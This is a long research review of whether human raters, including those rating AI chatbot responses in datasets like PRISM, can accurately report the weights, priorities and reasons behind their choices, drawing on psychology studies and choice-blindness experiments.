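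In a further experiment, 30 of the GPs saw only the information they asked for about each patient. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) reports that the GPs' ratings of the cues resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not of what affected their decisions. They may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had influenced them. Or medical training may have taught them which cues were important, and this may have affected both what they looked at and what they said.

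When people rate AI responses, they can easily give a lot of attention to something that has little influence on their choice. Mara might check every claim in both responses and find them all correct. Checking would take up most of her time, and accuracy would seem very important to her, but it could not explain why she preferred one response to the other.

### Is the person wrong, or the regression?

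People might know their weights but be unable to express them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this in two studies, one in 1989 in which students judged job offers, and *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), in which students judged possible roommates. They captured each student's weights, then asked the students to pick out their own set from an array that included everyone else's. The students succeeded far more often than they would have by chance. Yet in the 1989 study, according to Harries's summary, the average correlation between stated and captured weights was only 0.20 when the students rated the cues before the task, and 0.44 when they rated them afterwards.

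Recognising one's own weights requires different knowledge from stating them. To find their own set, the students had to know how they differed from the others. A student who overstated the importance of every cue could still succeed by knowing that salary mattered more to her than to most people. A researcher needs this knowledge of differences to explain why two raters disagree.

Harries repeated the test with GPs about ten months after they had made their judgments. Each GP saw 12 bar charts of captured weights and had three guesses, so random guessing would include the right chart 25% of the time. In the cholesterol task, 17 of 30 GPs picked out their own chart, and in the migraine task 12 of 30 did. Only one of eight did so in the hormone replacement therapy task, but that group was too small for us to conclude much. The GPs were no better at recognising the ratings they themselves had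 given. Those who recognised their captured weights had not stated their weights significantly more accurately than those who didn't. Recognising a chart does not prove that a GP knew the whole policy, because one memorable feature, such as an unusually high weight for smoking, might be enough to identify it.

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that the researcher and the person are both trying to recover the process behind the person's judgments. The researcher fits a regression to the judgments, while the person describes how they made them. When the two accounts disagree, either could be wrong, but researchers have usually treated the regression as correct.

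Rakow analysed the predictions of a formula as if a person had made them. The formula used seven cues to predict the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place. When Rakow ran a regression on its predictions for a series of applicants, only five cues were significant. A person who had followed the formula exactly and correctly named all seven cues would have seemed to claim two they hadn't used.

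This is a serious problem for studies that count cues, but less so for studies that correlate stated weights with captured ones. A cue too weak for the regression to detect usually has a small captured weight, and a person with good self-insight would also give it a small stated weight. Rakow's point also doesn't explain the stockings experiment, where position had a large effect that people denied.

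Rakow was commenting on a 2014 review by Ben Newell and David Shanks, who argued that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions comes from poor tests of awareness. In their view, a good test has to be reliable, sensitive enough to pick up what people know, relevant to the information that drove the behaviour, and close in time to the decision. Dividing 100 points among cues can fail on relevance because it assumes that the person adds up weighted cues. When Rakow and colleagues showed mental health practitioners descriptions of several kinds of rule, many chose rules that no division of 100 points could describe correctly, because they looked for different information in different cases or because a strength in one cue could not make up for a weakness in another.

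But letting people describe more complicated rules hadn't solved the problem in earlier research. Harries reviewed studies that collected people's rules through interviews, questionnaires or recordings of them thinking aloud, and those rules still predicted their judgments less well than a simple regression did. She also tested whether non-linear rules could explain her GPs' errors, and concluded that they could not. To settle the matter, researchers needed a method that allowed for several kinds of rule and had been tested on choosers whose rules they already knew.

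### One hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues developed such a method. They recruited 300 US adults for each of three experiments, matching the population by age, race and gender. In the first two, each person made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes to rent. A table described each pair by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The third experiment used real films, described by users' ratings of qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers had each participant watch the trailer of one of the films they had picked. They told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

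Afterwards, participants stated their weights in three ways. They rated how much each attribute had mattered, ticked those they had cared about, and named the one they had used most. They also said how well three simplifying rules described their choices:

- choosing by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, and not by how much.

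The workable combinations of these rules, together with the ordinary weighted sum, gave six possible methods of choosing. To obtain each person's captured weights, Morris and colleagues averaged the weights fitted under all six methods, according to how probable each method was for that person. This approach largely answers Rakow's objection. In tests on simulated choosers, it identified the right simplifying rules for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

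| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and captured weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who correctly reported their method of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |

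People who chose by a single attribute raise the average correlations. Someone who looked only at size has a captured weight of 1 for size and 0 for the other eight attributes. Her correlation is 1 if she says she looked only at size, and −0.125 if she names the wrong attribute. Most people who chose by a single attribute named the right one. People who chose this way made up about half of the participants in the experiments with homes, but only 15% in the one with films. The averages remain high even without them.

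The correlation could also be high because people know which attributes they ignored. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films, so people knew much less about the relative importance of their top attributes for films than for homes. The captured weights may also be less certain in the film experiment, because attributes such as plot and dialogue are probably correlated.

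Part of any such correlation requires no self-knowledge, since almost anyone could guess that a tenant would prefer less traffic. To measure how accurately people could report someone else's weights, Morris and colleagues matched each new participant with someone from the first experiment with homes or from the one with films. These observers watched all 100 of that person's choices, copied each one by pressing the same button, and then reported the person's weights and method. Morris and colleagues paid the observers according to their accuracy, but the original participants had no such incentive.

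The observers did fairly well with homes, but the people who had made the choices did better in both experiments. For homes, their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the captured weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these people had self-insight. The test was also harder than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the observers saw the actual choices rather than just a one-line description of each factor.

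Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation but do not claim to have proved it. People might instead have remembered how they chose a home in the past, or had theories about themselves that a stranger would not share. However, experience with renting homes or watching films did not predict accuracy, and observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better than other observers. A researcher can use stated weights without settling this question, because an accurate report is useful whether it comes from introspection or memory.

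Specialists had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the experts accurately predicted how many people would correctly report their method of choosing: they said 36%, and the actual figures were 35% and 36%. Chance would give about 17%, so people knew something about their method, but most got at least part of it wrong.

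People varied widely in how accurately they described their weights, from almost perfectly to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention, experience and how insightful people believed they were, and none of these reliably predicted accuracy. The method a person used, how well the model fitted and whether the person had understood the questions explained at most 27% of the differences in accuracy about weights. Some of the spread may be noise, since the correlations were based on only nine attributes and nobody took the test twice to check how consistent the results were.

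A developer collecting preference data therefore could not find the raters with good self-insight by asking them how well they know themselves. The developer would have to estimate each rater's weights from roughly 100 judgments, and would then have much less need for the stated weights.

The older and newer results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Harries's GPs had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.69, between the 0.57 for films and the 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, though the tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Harries judged the GPs against perfect self-insight and emphasised what they got wrong, while Morris and colleagues judged their participants against observers and against experts' forecasts.

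A recent undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), reports a result that looks much worse. Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to have influenced their choices most, when guessing would give about 11%. But with just three choices per attribute, it is hard to tell which one mattered most. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations had shown that they needed many. Farber could not assign 53.8% of the participants to any systematic strategy, so the low figure may be due as much to poor estimates of the weights as to poor self-insight. People may also know less about how they choose food than about how they choose a home, but the thesis cannot separate these explanations.

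### When nobody lists the attributes

Participants who chose between homes could read in a table that one kitchen was better than the other. Someone rating AI responses has to infer the responses' qualities from the text. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is presented less explicitly. They also note that most choices outside the laboratory are not laid out in a table.

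The extra step makes a mismatch harder to interpret. Mara's captured weight for accuracy was far below the weight she stated, but the researcher had measured accuracy by counting correct claims. Mara may have meant how accurate a response seemed to her, and a longer response may seem more accurate because it gives more detail.

An increase of one standard deviation in length raised her scores by 11 points. Suppose 7 of those points came from longer responses seeming more accurate, and 4 from liking length itself. The number of correct claims contributed another 5 points. Because the number of claims and the length varied independently, their combined contribution through perceived accuracy is √(5² + 7²), or 8.6 points. Caution still contributes 4 points. Her captured weights would then be 52% for perceived accuracy, 24% for length and 24% for caution. Their correlation with her stated weights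 of 60%, 10% and 30% would be 0.92 instead of −0.72.

Under this interpretation, Mara knows what she values but not what makes a response seem accurate to her. A researcher could test this by asking her to score each response for accuracy and checking whether length predicts her scores. To reduce the risk of a halo effect, the researcher could collect these scores in a separate session, using responses that Mara has not yet judged overall.

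The distinction suggests which reports deserve the most trust. People who rate AI responses may be able to say how much they care about caution or thoroughness, much as tenants could for kitchens and size. They are less likely to know how much the order of the responses on the screen influenced them, as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers. Length and layout probably fall in between, since raters can see them but may not consider them good reasons for a preference. The finding that low importance ratings are more reliable than high ones may not apply to such features. The cues Harries listed were all facts about the patient that a doctor might reasonably consider, but people could easily give a low rating to a cue they have not noticed using, or do not want to admit using, even if it has a large effect.

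Professional raters may also give similar answers because their instructions often tell them which qualities to put first. When asked what mattered to them, they may repeat those instructions, as the GPs may have repeated their training. Morris and colleagues raise a related concern that participants may not want to reveal a bias, or even admit it to themselves, when their choices involve other people.

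The comparison with observers suggests a way to check for this in preference data. A researcher could predict Mara's choices from her own stated weights, then from Tom's, and then from the average of all the raters' weights. If her own weights predict her choices no better than the others, they may still describe fairly well what people in general value in a response, but they can't explain why she and Tom disagree.

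## Do stated priorities predict how people rate AI responses?

Chen and colleagues tested whether stated priorities are informative when raters have to judge a response's qualities for themselves. They compared what raters in the PRISM dataset said they valued with those raters' scores, and the result depended on how the researchers measured each attribute. Raters who put more emphasis on factual and informative answers did not favour responses full of names and numbers, but they tended to favour the models that other raters had found factual and informative.

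### The PRISM raters

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They chose 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and found the rest through 33 studies in other countries. The raters were born in 75 countries and all spoke English, but white, Western and educated people were still overrepresented. They spent an average of 70 minutes on the task.

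Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good, so the raters could not simply repeat instructions, as professional raters may.

After filling in the survey of priorities, each rater was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered each opening prompt. The 21 included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all now three years old. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. The models didn't always comply, and the median response in Chen and colleagues' sample has 57 words. The software cut off about 13% of the responses mid-sentence.

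Most raters set the same priority sliders close to the top. On a scale from 0 to 100, average importance was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality, 87 for fluency, 81 for safety, 76 for covering several viewpoints and 70 for creativity. It was only 54 for reflecting the rater's own values, the attribute on which people differed most. Because the raw scores do little to distinguish one rater from another, Chen and colleagues used relative priorities. They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's seven answers and divided by the rater's standard deviation, so +1 means one standard deviation above the rater's own average. They had to exclude 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same importance.

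### Does a higher priority mean a higher reward?

Kirk and colleagues had found that the survey answers correlated only weakly with the attribute ratings people gave after each conversation, but both of these are self-reports. Chen and colleagues tested the stated priorities against the scores that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 opening responses in 7,978 conversations.

They compared responses to the same prompt by the same rater, so neither the topic nor a rater's general generosity could produce the result. In simplified form, their equation for a score is

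Score = α + Σ (β_k + γ_k S_k) X_k + effects of the model and screen position + e

Here α is a constant for the conversation, X_k is the measured level of attribute k in the response, and S_k is the rater's relative priority for that attribute. The weight β_k is the number of points a rater with an average priority adds for each additional standard deviation of the attribute. The key number is γ_k, which is how much that weight rises with each additional step of priority. Suppose that β is 2 and γ is 1 for safety. If Mara's relative priority for safety is +1 and Tom's is −1, she adds 3 points for each standard deviation of safety and he adds 1. If γ were zero, both would add 2 points regardless of their priorities.

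To estimate γ, the researchers needed a value of X for every response, and they tried three ways of measuring it. The table illustrates each measure with the attribute "factual and informative" and gives its average γ across all seven attributes when the equation includes all three measures.

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.09 |
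| Lens composite | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict raters' perceptions of factuality | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Aggregate profile | How factual other raters found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.23 |

When Chen and colleagues tested each measure separately, the averages were similar, at 0.08, 0.42 and 0.93.

A text proxy is a single feature that software can calculate, such as the number of cautious phrases like "be careful" for safety, or of phrases like "on the other hand" for viewpoints. Proxies are easy to check but often fail to capture what people mean by the attribute. For example, a response can be full of names and dates that are all wrong. Chen and colleagues compared each proxy with raters' own perceptions of the responses they had chosen. On a standardised scale, the association was 0.09 for fluency, 0.08 for viewpoints, 0.01 for both factuality and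 helpfulness, and −0.01 for safety.

Such weak proxies could hide a real effect. Suppose raters reward a perceived attribute by 0.85 points more for each step of priority, and a text proxy has a correlation of 0.1 with their perception. The proxy would show an effect of only about 0.085. With a standard error of 0.08, a test would miss an effect that small about four times in five. The result of zero therefore shows only that priorities don't predict how raters respond to these particular features. Priorities could still predict how raters respond to the attributes they perceive.

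To do better with the same text, Chen and colleagues built a "lens composite" for each attribute, which is the combination of twelve features that best predicted perceptions in one half of the raters. They then applied it to the other half. If longer responses seem more factual to people, for example, length counts towards the composite for factuality. The composites still predicted perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12 in the other half. Their average γ falls between the other two, but the data are not enough to confirm that it differs from either.

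An aggregate profile does not depend on the text of a response, so every response by the same model gets the same profile. For each of the 21 models, Chen and colleagues averaged the attribute scores that raters had given their favourite responses, using only the half of the raters whose judgments they were not trying to explain. They also removed the part of the scores that each rater's own priorities could predict, in case people who care about an attribute see it differently. A γ of 0.85 therefore shows that people who emphasise an attribute lean towards models that others find strong on it, but not whether they noticed that quality in the response they were rating.

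This could happen without any specific match between priorities and attributes if some models were better at everything. The seven profiles are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the models. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, such as safety with creativity, the average γ dropped from 0.93 to −0.06. When they removed the quality that all seven profiles share, the correct pairs still gave 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08. So some of the match is specific to the attribute. It was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, and too weak to detect for creativity and for reflecting the rater's values.

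Even the best result is modest. If Mara is one step above her own average on an attribute and Tom is one step below his, a γ of 0.85 makes their rewards for it differ by 1.7 points per standard deviation, while a rater's highest and lowest scores in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The comparison of the three measures was also exploratory. In the test that Chen and colleagues planned in advance, which used the text proxies, the average γ was 0.09 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25).

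### The cues nobody asked about

The same equation gives the average rater's weight for each cue. Some of the heaviest cues had no slider in the survey.

| Cue | Change in score per standard deviation | Matching slider in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
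| Coherence | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Cautious phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Chen and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120. They had planned to include length after seeing that it was related to the ratings. Kirk and colleagues had also found that extra characters and numbered lists raised scores in PRISM, while refusals lowered them.

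The model's identity and the response's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding the seven text proxies and the five other cues raised that to 25.6%. Most of the variation comes from something else, such as the content of the answers, or is noise, so these results do not show that length is the main reason people prefer one response to another.

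The equation accounts for differences between models, so the weight on length does not only reflect better models writing more. In later turns, where raters compared two responses by the same model, longer responses still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. The weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. It also rose with the length of the prompt, which may be because people who write long questions want fuller answers.

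Raters may also treat length as a sign of qualities they value, as Mara might if long answers seem more accurate to her. Raters found longer responses more factual and informative, and length was more closely related to these judgments than any of the other eleven features was.

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 of the raters choose between four responses to the same prompt, all from versions of a newer model, Llama 3.1. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a response 100 characters longer than an otherwise evenly matched one would win about 61% of the time.

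The same experiment suggests that length may stand in for other traits. An AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on how specific they were, how much they flattered or agreed with the user, and how much the AI acted like a friend. Conversations with longer responses scored higher on all three traits. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity raised a rating by 4.9 points out of 100, and each point of flattery and agreement raised it by 2.3. Chen and colleagues did not measure specificity, so their weight for length probably includes some of the effect of specificity.

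Both experiments used short responses. In PRISM-X, opening responses averaged between 262 and 355 characters, depending on the model version. People who prefer 80 words to 40 won't necessarily prefer 800 to 400, so a developer cannot use these results to predict how raters would judge the long answers that current chatbots often give.

### Asking for a shorter answer

The survey had no slider for length, but raters could mention it when they commented on a conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect phrases such as "too wordy" or "more detail". The rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of raters and for longer or more detailed ones from 24%.

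These comments matched the ratings. For each rater, the researchers subtracted the share of conversations with a request for longer answers from the share with a request for shorter ones, leaving out the conversation whose scores they were trying to explain. A rater who asked for shorter answers in an additional third of the other conversations gave length about 2 points less weight, where the average weight was 5.56. The relationship was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so raters were not just describing scores they had already given.

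A single comment had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in the same conversation. One comment is a much noisier sign of a stable taste than the average of several, so if a stable taste explains both results, we should expect the effect for a single comment to be roughly a quarter as large. The 95% interval barely includes an effect of that size.

The rules for detecting requests are crude. In a sample checked by an independent coder, about three quarters of the requests they detected were genuine, but they found only about a fifth of all requests. They missed indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples. Such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, though Chen and colleagues warn that they can't be sure of the direction of the bias here.

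Raters' relative priorities were much less informative than their comments. When the researchers put the comments and the seven priorities in the same equation, the comments still helped predict how much weight raters gave to length, but the relative priorities added nothing detectable. The raw importance ratings did add some information. People who said it was important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. This pattern might be real, but it is a single unexpected result among many tests and needs to appear in new data before anyone relies on it.

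The comparison doesn't quite show that concrete statements predict ratings and abstract ones don't, because the comments were about length and the sliders were not. Raters may know what length they want, but a factuality slider gives them no way to say so. A slider labelled "It is important that responses are short" might have predicted ratings as well as the comments did. Several raters used the survey's "other" box to ask for brief or even blunt answers. Raters also wrote their comments after reading real responses but set the sliders beforehand, so experience could account for part of the difference.

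Either way, even carefully stated priorities give a developer little idea of whether Tom wants a 50-word answer or a 100-word one, so it makes more sense to ask him directly.

### Why priorities and ratings match so weakly

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, more than one of which could be true.

Raters may lack self-insight. If they had none, their stated priorities should not match their ratings, however well the researchers measured the attributes. The result for the aggregate profiles counts against this extreme version, since people's priorities did help predict which models they would favour. It does not show how much insight people have, because that would require a reliable estimate of each rater's own weights, which about six conversations per person cannot provide.

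Poor measurement is the explanation with the most direct support. Most of the text proxies barely matched the perceptions they were meant to represent, and the match between ratings and stated priorities appeared when the researchers used perceptions instead. The reasons raters gave for single choices also followed their perceptions more closely than they followed the text features.

But the profiles, unlike the proxies, are averages. Raters scored nearly 8,000 chosen responses, so each model's profile rests on about 190 of them on average in each half of the data. Averaging removes a lot of noise, which could strengthen the match with priorities even if raters' perceptions had no special importance. Averaging the text proxies for each model too would test this. If those averages matched priorities about as well as the profiles do, averaging would be the better explanation. The profiles also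 cover only the responses that raters liked best. A model that often refused to answer might still have a good profile for helpfulness, because raters rarely chose its refusals.

A stated priority may also fail to predict ratings because it isn't relevant to the conversation. A rater may care deeply about safety but ask only for recipes and travel tips. In the unguided conversations, raters marked safety as irrelevant to their choice 11% of the time and their own values as irrelevant 21% of the time. Kirk and colleagues suggested that a sincere priority could also have no visible effect on ratings if none of the four responses seemed safe to the rater, or if a person who wants safe AI in general enjoys provoking an outspoken model during a short paid task.

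Two simpler explanations seem less likely. One is that people had no settled priorities and answered the survey more or less at random. When the 530 returning raters saw the description of a good AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. That figure may overstate how stable their views were, because people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and nearly half of them edited the text when they had the chance. It also covers only the written descriptions, since nobody has repeated the slider questions. Still, it would be surprising if people with such stable descriptions had chosen their priorities at random.

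The other explanation is that the ratings are too noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater gave the identical response two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. They had searched for large gaps, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. Random noise in the scores makes γ harder to estimate precisely, but it doesn't push the average towards zero. Excluding the 10% of raters who gave the most uneven scores to responses from the same model raised the average γ for the text proxies only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.14.

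The data are not enough to determine how much each of the four main explanations contributes. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this. Researchers would write responses that differ in independently checked attributes and in cues such as length. Before rating them, people would state both abstract priorities and concrete preferences about the same qualities. Any remaining difference between the stated priorities and preferences would then have to come from how people were asked.

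### Choices between stories and between lotteries

The *LiteraryTaste* dataset (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to give a more pessimistic answer. Sixty paid readers filled in a survey on their reading habits, their favourite genres and the importance of 12 qualities, such as "skillful and rich language" and "surprising content / plot". They then chose between 100 pairs of literary texts. The texts were excerpts of about 150 words from novels, poems and amateur stories, along with some written by AI. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

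A language model trained on a reader's own choices predicted that reader's remaining choices with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers reached 62.4%, or 63.4% for readers who were not in its training data. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences had limited use.

The gap is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers trained each personal model on 90 choices and tested it on the other 10, repeating this until they had tested every choice. Each time, they kept whichever of ten stages of training did best on the 10 test choices. If a model guessed at random, independently at each stage, its best stage would still score about 74% on average. Successive stages of the same training are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it could be considerable. Logistic regression, a simpler method that did not involve this selection,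 scored about 62% when trained on a reader's own choices, the same as the best model that used the survey.

The best survey model starts with one set of weights for all readers, then adjusts them using each reader's survey answers. Much of the model's accuracy could come from tastes that most readers share. We can't tell how much the survey added without testing the shared weights alone.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may have been too few, or that people's statements may contradict their choices. The sample size is a serious problem, because the model had only 54 readers from whom to learn how tastes depend on the 93 numbers describing each reader. The excerpts were also a poor test of some stated tastes. A reader who loves gripping plots or stories based on real events has little chance to act on that preference in 150 words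 from the middle of a novel.

Stated preferences predicted choices better when the options were simple. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose between pairs of lotteries described by a few numbers, such as the average and maximum payment. After 13 choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, then made 13 new choices themselves. An agent given only the written instructions predicted 71% of the new choices, and one given only the earlier choices predicted 74%. The participants could look back at their earlier choices while they wrote, which raters filling in a survey of priorities cannot do.

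The instructions fell short because of what people wrote, not because words can't describe such preferences. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model write the instructions in the same setting, an agent using them predicted about as well as one given people's past choices. Participants also had to decide whether their own instructions or their past choices should guide an agent, and they picked the more accurate option no more often than chance.

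## Do the reasons given for a choice explain that choice?

A stated reason should be easier to get right than a stated priority, because it covers only the choice the rater has just made. How far we can trust the reason depends on what the rater is doing when they give it.

Suppose Mara says she chose Response A, the long answer about rice, because it was thorough. She may be reporting only that it seemed thorough to her. She may be identifying the cue that caused her choice, such as the advice on storage temperatures, without which she would have picked Response B. Or something else may have caused her choice, perhaps that A came first on the screen, and she justified it by looking back through the text for something to praise.

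Each possibility needs a different test. A researcher can check a reported perception against Mara's criterion scores. The researcher has to remove the storage temperatures to check a claim about a cue, and see whether she still prefers A. The researcher can test whether she makes up justifications afterwards by telling her she chose the other response and seeing whether she defends it.

### Reasons and perceptions in PRISM

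After each conversation, the PRISM raters scored their favourite opening response on seven attributes, then rated how important each attribute had been in their choice. Chen and colleagues tested what predicted these importance ratings. They measured everything relative to a rater's own average for that attribute, so raters who give high ratings to everything could not produce the result. The numbers in the table are standardised, so 0.5 means that the importance rating rises by half a standard deviation when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

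| Predictor of the stated reason | Text features only | Adding the rater's perception of the same attribute | Adding perceptions of the other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy for the attribute | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Length | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Lists and headings | 0.021 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Perception of the same attribute | – | 0.547 | 0.478 |
| Average perception of the other attributes | – | – | 0.121 |

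Raters who found a response unusually helpful tended to say they had chosen it for its helpfulness. The software's estimate of how helpful the response was made almost no difference to whether they gave that reason. So the reasons agree well with what raters said they perceived, but we can learn little from them about which features of the text led to the choice.

The gap between 0.55 and 0.03 reflects poor text proxies at least as much as any ignorance on the raters' part. The proxies barely matched raters' perceptions, with an average association of about 0.03 across the seven attributes. Even if every rater's reasons had copied their perceptions exactly, the association between reasons and proxies would have been about 0.03. Length is a better test because software measures it perfectly and it had the largest effect on scores. But the form had no option for length, so a rater who liked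 a long response could only call it informative or helpful.

The high figure may also be misleading. Raters answered both sets of questions on the same occasion, about the same response, in nearly the same words. A rater who has just scored a response 90 for being well-written may feel inconsistent giving 20 to "I chose this response because it was well-written". Raters may also have worked out their reasons only after choosing, and adjusted their view of the response to fit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the shared wording and this reconstruction could both contribute. When they entered all seven perceptions together, each reason was associated mainly with the perception of its own attribute. This rules out the idea that raters were expressing only a general liking, but shared wording could still explain the result because it would produce the same pattern.

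Because the form left out the rejected responses, it also cannot show whether the attribute a rater named could have affected the choice. A rater who gets four harmless pancake recipes can truthfully say that safety mattered, but safety cannot have decided between them. Raters scored their chosen responses higher on safety than on any other attribute, with an average of 85 out of 100.

Reasons were much more repeatable than captured weights. Chen and colleagues split each rater's conversations into two random halves and correlated the results. The correlations for reasons were between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on the attribute, while the average for captured weights was 0.02. Part of the consistency in reasons comes from raters' habits in using the sliders. When the researchers looked only at which attributes a rater emphasised relative to the others, the correlations fell to between 0.29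 and 0.54. The correlation for weights is low mainly because raters had only about six conversations each. Even in simulations where each rater had stable weights, and these varied between raters as much as the real weights seem to, the correlations were below 0.05.

A rater can give the same reason repeatedly and still be wrong about why she made her choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about where people's explanations come from, Mara may cite accuracy in all six conversations regardless of what actually swayed her.

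### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Researchers can catch people justifying a choice after the fact by testing for choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down.

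The explanations for swapped choices did not differ from those for unswapped choices in emotion, detail or confidence, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Johansson also said that interviews afterwards confirmed that people were not simply too embarrassed to mention the swap.

The effect also occurs with options that are easier to tell apart than the faces. The faces in each pair were about equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, so people may have had too little at stake to notice. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it, after the researchers had switched the contents of the containers. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the pair was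 cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference data. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic, viewing each pair side by side and picking the better response. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed only one response, without its A or B label, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the rater had rejected.

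Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none of their four swaps. The equivalent rate for faces was 13%, and in a study of moral opinions people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

Wu then had AI models sort the reasons according to which response they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the rater wrote | Number | Share | Example |
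|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that fits the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were not in the text on the screen |
| A reason that fits the response on the screen | 42 | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that the chosen response did not contain |
| A reason too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

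The 42 reasons that fit the substituted text are the clearest evidence that some raters justified their choices after the fact. One rater had chosen an answer that said people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised it for "specific and accurate information". The supposed accuracy of the second answer could not have been the reason the rater chose the first.

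Wu emphasises how few people noticed the swap, but the 69 reasons that fit the original choice matter just as much for anyone who wants to use stated reasons. The raters who gave them described the response they had preferred while looking at a different one, which would hardly ever happen if people made up their reasons from whatever was in front of them. Among the reasons that the coders could trace and that did not mention the swap, 62% fit the original choice. Raters have to remember what a response said to know why they preferred it, but they can remember it without knowing why.

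Wu does not provide the comparison needed to interpret this figure. Both responses answer the same question, so a remark about extra detail could fit either one, and a coder has to guess. The raters also wrote 300 reasons on ordinary trials. If the coders had sorted those too, we would know how often they trace a genuine reason to the wrong response.

The 9% also counts only objections, and some people may have noticed a swap without objecting. Nine raters who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although some of them may have realised it only when asked. Wu cites a 2025 experiment by Grassi and colleagues in which changes in pupil size suggested that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. Paid raters may also stay silent because they blame a software fault or worry that a complaint will delay their payment.

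Many of these raters probably had no strong preference to defend, since their choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Choice blindness may therefore be less common among experts judging long answers in their own field, especially when both responses stay on the screen, but nobody has tested this. The results tentatively suggest that written reasons explain choices least well for close pairs, where raters also disagree most.

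### What the altered labels did to reward models

The choice-blindness experiment does not show that preference data contain wrong labels. Each rater had already chosen before the page swapped in the other response, and ordinary rating software makes no such swap. Wu's separate experiment with reward models used labels that Wu had flipped at random, not the swaps that raters missed, so the 91% rate of unnoticed swaps cannot be used to estimate how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

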